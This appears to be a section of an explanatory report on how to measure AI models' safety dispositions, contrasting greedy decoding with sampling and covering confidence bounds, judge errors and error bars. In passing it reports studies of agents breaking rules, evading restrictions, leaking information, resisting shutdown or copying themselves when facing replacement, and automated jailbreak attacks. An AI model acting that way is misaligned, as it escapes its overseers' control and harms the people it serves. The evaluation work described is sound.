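These loop rates come from mathematics and science questions, so they may not carry over to harmful requests. But a transcript that loops never reaches a reply, so a safety score depends on how the tester counts such transcripts. Suppose a reasoning model receives 1,000 harmful requests under greedy decoding. It loops on 300 and replies to the other 700, and 70 of those replies are harmful.

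| Treatment of loops | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as safe, because they contain nothing harmful | 7% |
| Left out | 10% |
| Counted as compliance, because they contain no refusal | 37% |

Leaving out the replies that loop changes which requests the test covers. Suppose half of the requests are hard to reason about and half are easy, and the model loops on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones, as the smaller OpenThinker3 model did in mathematics. Hard requests then make up only 36% of the remaining replies. If the model is more likely to give harmful replies to hard requests, the test will underestimate how often it gives them.

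A looping transcript may also contain harmful material before the loop starts. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, studied a system that used a language model to explain the code of financial software. The model would start with valid business rules or diagrams, then repeat itself until it hit the token limit. In a safety test, a model could similarly give a full set of dangerous instructions and then repeat the last line thousands of times, and a scorer that discards every looping transcript would miss the instructions.

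### One path through an agent's task

An agent can finish its task under greedy decoding in a run that is a poor guide to what users will see. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, and the most probable option at each one has a probability of 0.95. The chance that a sampled run takes the most probable option every time is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The other 92% of runs take a less probable option at least once, and on average two or three times.

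| Probability of the favourite | 10 decisions | 50 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Like 100 heads from a biased coin, the greedy run is the most probable single run but still an unusual one. Many departures from it are harmless, such as reading two files in a different order, but others can matter. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each of 50 decisions of taking a shortcut that breaks the rules. The greedy run never breaks them, because obeying is the more likely choice at every decision, but 64% of sampled runs break them at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

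That figure assumes the decisions are independent. If one shortcut makes another more likely, then at the same average rate fewer runs would contain violations, but those runs would contain more of them. As with single replies, a greedy run can also overstate the problem, for example if the agent has a 55% chance of taking a forbidden shortcut at one decision and never takes one elsewhere.

A greedy run also shows the agent's behaviour only in the situations that run reaches. If the first command chosen by greedy decoding always works, the test doesn't show what the agent does after a command fails, when it might look for a way around a restriction. Sampled runs can reach that situation because they sometimes start with a different command. More greedy runs of the same task won't help much, because they mostly repeat the same steps.

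### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

Repeated greedy runs do not always produce the same output, as the flips at temperature 0 in Larsen's refusal tests showed. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of the steps in a sum can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

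*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order varies. The usual software for running language models avoids operations that depend on which of a graphics chip's many processors finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common theory that the order varies because those processors finish their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same output.

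But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's result can change slightly depending on how many other people are using the service.

Such tiny changes matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A rounding difference can swap their order, and everything after that word may then differ.

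Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

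These differences can grow larger when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of GPUs can change greedy replies, especially those of reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the letter problem five times under greedy decoding, they got two different solutions, only one of which was correct.

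Variation between repeated greedy runs can't replace sampling, because it comes from the hardware and the traffic and so doesn't estimate the behaviour rate. Suppose a model's first token leads to refusal with probability 0.500 and to compliance with probability 0.499. If sampled, the model would comply about half the time. In repeated greedy runs, it might comply in none, a few or nearly all, depending on how the server rounds.

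Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The software is slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output the goal, though they accept that it is useful for finding bugs and for some audits. They distinguish it from distributional reproducibility, which means the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same from one set of runs to the next. A tester measuring dispositions needs stable frequencies.

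If the software always computes the same probabilities, a tester who reuses the sampler's seed will get the same sampled reply. Sampling with the repaired software can therefore be as repeatable as greedy decoding.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Outside testers can no longer choose greedy decoding for recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values will cause an error. Reasoning is always on, and developers can only adjust how much effort the model puts in. The change began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same restriction for Claude Sonnet 5.

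AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, lists the sampling settings that an earlier model in the series accepts. Temperature and top-p can be left unset; otherwise, temperature must be 1 and top-p must be at least 0.99 and below 1. Top-k is not available. These settings are close to those that Keeling and Street considered the least arbitrary, a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off. Outside testers of this earlier model therefore sample from close to its unaltered probabilities.

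Even with one reply per prompt, the errors of such a test tend to balance out over many prompts.

The change also makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model has a 4% chance of giving a harmful reply to each prompt. A tester ran it at temperature 0 last year and now tests a successor that accepts only temperature 1. Even if the two models have identical probabilities, the measured harm rate could rise from 0% to about 4%, making the successor look less safe. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to rerun the older model at temperature 1.

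Anyone who downloads an open model can still run it with greedy decoding, and the limits on Claude's customers don't show which settings Anthropic can use in its own tests. But outside testers need to check that their settings take effect. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 and processes the request without an error message. A tester who asks for temperature 0 there could mistakenly publish replies from the model's default settings as the results of greedy decoding.

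## How should a model's dispositions be measured?

To find out what a model is disposed to do, a tester should run it the way its users do, collect more than one reply per prompt, and count. The steps are:

1. Set the model up exactly as the company runs it for users.
2. Draw several replies to each prompt, with fresh random numbers each time.
3. Sort the replies into behaviour classes.
4. Work out the behaviour rate for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
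5. State how far chance could have pushed these figures from the true ones.

### Matching the settings and sorting the replies

Settings other than temperature also matter. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in set-up. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the chat formatting that Meta recommends and on 85% with the formatting in Hugging Face's library. Without a system prompt, it succeeded on 47%. A tester should therefore copy the whole set-up. The tester should also let each reply finish, since a harmful passage may come late. If customers can choose the temperature, the tester should try the common choices separately.

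Sorting thousands of replies usually requires a judge model, and these judges can be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 replies that people had verified. The judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on the unusual replies that attacks produce. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

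Narrow questions help a judge avoid mistakes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, asked their judge about one specific act in each scenario, such as whether the model had suppressed a particular message, and rewrote the judge's instructions until mistakes were rare. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

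A hundred checks are too few to measure rare behaviour. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of the harmful replies and 2% of the harmless ones will flag about 2.9% of all replies. That is almost three times the true rate of harm. Reading all the flagged replies removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful replies that the judge missed.

### What a run of harmless replies rules out

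Suppose a tester samples 100 replies to one prompt and none is harmful. The true harm rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Scholten and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee with the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. The bound is the highest rate at which so few harmful replies would still turn up at least 5% of the time. If none of n replies is harmful, we find it by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

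p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 ÷ n for large n. If S replies are harmful, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S, which most statistics software can compute.

| Sampled replies | Harmful | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.3% |

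The method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. A tester who computes a separate bound for each of 100 prompts should expect up to five to be too low. To be 95% sure that all 100 bounds are right, the tester can allow each only a 0.05% chance of being too low. The bound for 1,024 harmless replies then rises from 0.3% to 0.7%.

A greedy reply gives no such bound because it is not a random draw. Model A, the toy model, complied in 67% of sampled replies, but a thousand greedy refusals from it would still count as a single observation.

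The number of samples also limits how rare a behaviour the test can detect. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples, a rate below 1/n will probably show up as zero. To measure very low success rates on mathematics problems, the researchers drew at least 16,384 answers to each problem, then continued until they had 10 correct answers or had drawn 32,768 in total.

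Some tests grade each reply from 0 to 1 instead of calling it harmful or harmless. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that a reply scores above a threshold x. They take the share of sampled replies above x and add a margin of

√(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. The margin is about 12 percentage points for 100 replies and 3.8 for 1,024. That is much looser than 0.3%, but it holds for every threshold at once, so the tester can choose x after seeing the scores. If the threshold is fixed in advance, each reply either passes it or doesn't, and the tighter bound applies.

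These guarantees cover only the prompt the tester used, a limit that Scholten and colleagues acknowledge.

### More prompts or more replies per prompt?

For an average over many prompts, there are two sources of chance error. The tester might have picked unusually easy or hard prompts, and the model might have given unusually good or bad replies to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With N prompts, K sampled replies to each, and a behaviour rate p that differs between prompts,

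variance of the average = Var(p) ÷ N + E[p(1 − p)] ÷ (N × K)

Var(p) measures how much the rates differ between prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] measures how much replies to the same prompt vary, on average. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

Suppose the average harm rate is 0.1 and the rates have a variance of 0.01. Then E[p(1 − p)] is 0.1 − (0.1² + 0.01) = 0.08, and the formula gives:

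| Prompts (N) | Replies per prompt (K) | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 points |

Sampling ten replies per prompt instead of one cuts the error by more than half, but another 90 hardly help, because the differences between prompts remain. With the same total number of replies, 5,000 prompts with one reply each would give a smaller error than 500 prompts with ten. In practice, though, good prompts are scarce, and one reply per prompt tells a tester almost nothing about the rate for any particular prompt.

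Treating 5,000 replies to 500 prompts as 5,000 independent observations understates the standard error, giving 0.4 points instead of 0.6. Grouped prompts, such as ten rewordings of one request, cause a similar problem. Miller's correction for grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions shared passages.

When a single token determines what the model does, the tester can read the behaviour rate from that token's probability, and the second term of the formula disappears. But Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. The shortcut also doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers.

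Greedy decoding also makes the second term disappear, but it can bias the score. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose ("Don't touch the thermostat!"). Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. Its sampled answers would be right 67% of the time on average. Under greedy decoding, it gets a question right whenever that chance is above one half, which is the case for 75% of the questions. Adding questions doesn't correct this. With 50,000, the standard error would be 0.2 points, but the score would still be about eight points too high.

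The greedy score is also less precise than one based on ten sampled answers per question. Rounding every rate to 0 or 1 makes the questions differ more from one another, and in this example it raises the variance between questions fivefold. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points under greedy decoding and 1.1 with ten sampled answers each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar tradeoff on a programming test. In comparisons between pairs of models, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from the choice of questions, which extra samples per question can't reduce.

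If sampled answers to each prompt in a safety test are harmful less than half the time, greedy decoding can give a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, however many prompts the test includes.

### The case for greedy tests

A small budget is a reason to sample fewer replies per prompt, but not to use greedy decoding. Researchers at universities often have little money, and ten replies per prompt cost ten times as much to generate and judge as one. But one sampled reply costs no more than one greedy reply, and over many prompts the average of single sampled replies has no systematic error.

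For some attacks, even a larger K adds little compute. One common attack searches for a string of text that breaks a model's defences. According to Beyer and colleagues, its default settings require 256,000 runs of the model per prompt. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, so sampling ten replies to the finished prompt would add about 2% to the compute.

Greedy tests are also easy to repeat, at least roughly, which helps developers check an installation or reproduce a reported fault. But sampling with a recorded seed can serve the same purposes on suitable software, and repeating an output doesn't show that it is representative.

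A developer might also use greedy replies to detect changes between two versions of a model, since a changed reply means that something in the model or the software has changed. But the number of changed replies is a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed. The greedy reply to a prompt can flip from safe to harmful when the harm rate rises from 49% to 51%, yet stay the same when the rate rises from 1% to 40%.

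A better way to compare versions is to sample replies from both on the same prompts, take the difference on each prompt, and average those differences. This removes much of the noise, because prompts that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. Wang reports that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, comparing two models' overall scores from one answer per question reveals only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing them question by question, with many answers to each, can reveal differences of 2 to 4 points. His data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the gain could be different for safety tests.

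The best argument for greedy decoding is that some models have such sharp preferences that one reply is enough. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, answered rephrased yes-or-no questions almost entirely with "yes" or almost entirely with "no". Weaker models, such as Llama 3.1, were closer to an even split. When a model is that consistent, its greedy answer is a good summary of its usual answer. But the greedy answer looks the same whether the model would give it 99% or 51% of the time, so the tester needs token probabilities, or repeated samples on some of the prompts, to tell how sharp the preference is. Even when the preference is sharp, the greedy answer doesn't show how often the model would produce a rare harmful one.

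A harmful greedy reply still shows that the model can produce that text, and that it does so reliably for anyone who runs it with greedy decoding. A greedy test uses the right settings for a product that uses greedy decoding.

### Do the prompts matter more than the decoding?

Someone could accept all this and still think it misses the main problem, because the choice of prompt often changes a result more than the choice of decoding does. In an example from Biderman and colleagues, Mistral 7B scored 50.1% on a science test with one common question layout and 72.4% with another.

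An agent's average rate of misbehaviour can hide large differences between situations. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, tested 23 models as agents in 11 simulated workplaces, each with an opportunity to do something that people hadn't approved. They varied 12 features of these workplaces, such as whether the company planned to replace the AI, and collected 628,653 runs at temperature 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of its runs in one scenario as a company's email assistant, but in none of 1,448 runs in a variation where the misbehaviour was leaking information.

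The features with the largest effects included giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and the company's, and telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of. Järviniemi and colleagues measured each effect as a change in the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%. They consider such changes more informative than the rates because a change can help distinguish between explanations. For example, if a model resists shutdown, it may be protecting itself, or the scenario may have manipulated it into resisting. One way to tell is to remove the threat to the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

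In the first versions of the scenarios, the models usually didn't misbehave at all, so the researchers adjusted the scenarios until the models did. The 89% is therefore not an estimate of what customers would see. This kind of adjustment can also create false effects. If a tester keeps rewriting a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, part of the final rate is due to luck. Removing the threat would then seem to reduce misbehavior even if the threat had no effect. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tried each rewrite on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

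The objection is right that no way of choosing tokens can reveal behaviour in a situation that nobody tested, but that isn't a reason to keep using greedy decoding. Järviniemi and colleagues sampled every run, so their study doesn't compare the effect of the scenario with the effect of decoding. Many of the changes they looked for were also in fairly low rates. If a feature raises the rate of misbehaviour from 5% to 10% in every version of a scenario, a greedy test may show no misbehaviour with or without it. Sampling didn't require them to test fewer versions either, since one run of each was enough for most of the study. They repeated runs, 30 times per version, only for a small subset, to separate the model's randomness from the effect of the scenario.

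A related criticism applies to tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to match what an agent built on the same model does. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that the company will replace it tomorrow and asks "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" A real agent would come across the news in an email, among chat messages about lunch and a document on fire safety. Nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice or offer it two options. It would act in small steps, each of which might look harmless, and respond to the results as it went.

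They cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question whether questionnaire answers carry over to agents. In their view, questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks that arise in chats.

If they are right, a thousand sampled answers to a questionnaire would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Confidence bounds can't reveal this error because they account only for random variation in sampling. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest training a model to have a known bad tendency, then checking whether the test detects it in various situations and with various software around the model. If the test misses the tendency, its results for other models shouldn't reassure anyone.

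### Error bars and rates for each prompt

Miller recommends reporting the standard error in brackets beside each score, along with the number of prompts and, if the prompts are related, the number of groups they fall into. A harm rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 8.8% to 11.2% (1.96 standard errors on either side). A safety report should also give the sampling settings, the number of replies per prompt and the judge's error rates.

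The usual standard error fails when a test finds no harm, because it comes out as zero. The tester should instead use the Clopper-Pearson upper bound and state which prompts it covers. Suppose a test samples ten replies to each of 500 prompts and none is harmful. The bound on the average harm rate for those 500 prompts is 0.06%, based on all 5,000 replies. For new prompts from the same source, the bound rises to 0.6%, because a few prompts might always lead to harm and the test had only 500 chances to include one.

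An average isn't enough for some purposes, so Wang asks testers to publish results for each question, ideally with several answers to each. For example, two models can have the same average harm rate of 10% but carry different risks when people retry a prompt. If every prompt has a 10% harm rate, someone who sends one ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a tenth of the prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do, the chance for a randomly chosen prompt stays at 10%. Results for each question also let a company with unusual customers recompute the average with more weight on the prompts those customers send.

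Rates for single prompts are noisy when K is small. With ten replies, a prompt whose true harm rate is 10% will produce no harmful replies 35% of the time. Picking out the worst prompts makes the problem worse. If 500 prompts all had a true rate of 10%, the worst of them would typically produce four or five harmful replies out of ten, and a tester might report it as dangerous even though it was no different from the others. Drawing a new set of replies to the worst prompts and estimating their rates from those alone fixes this.
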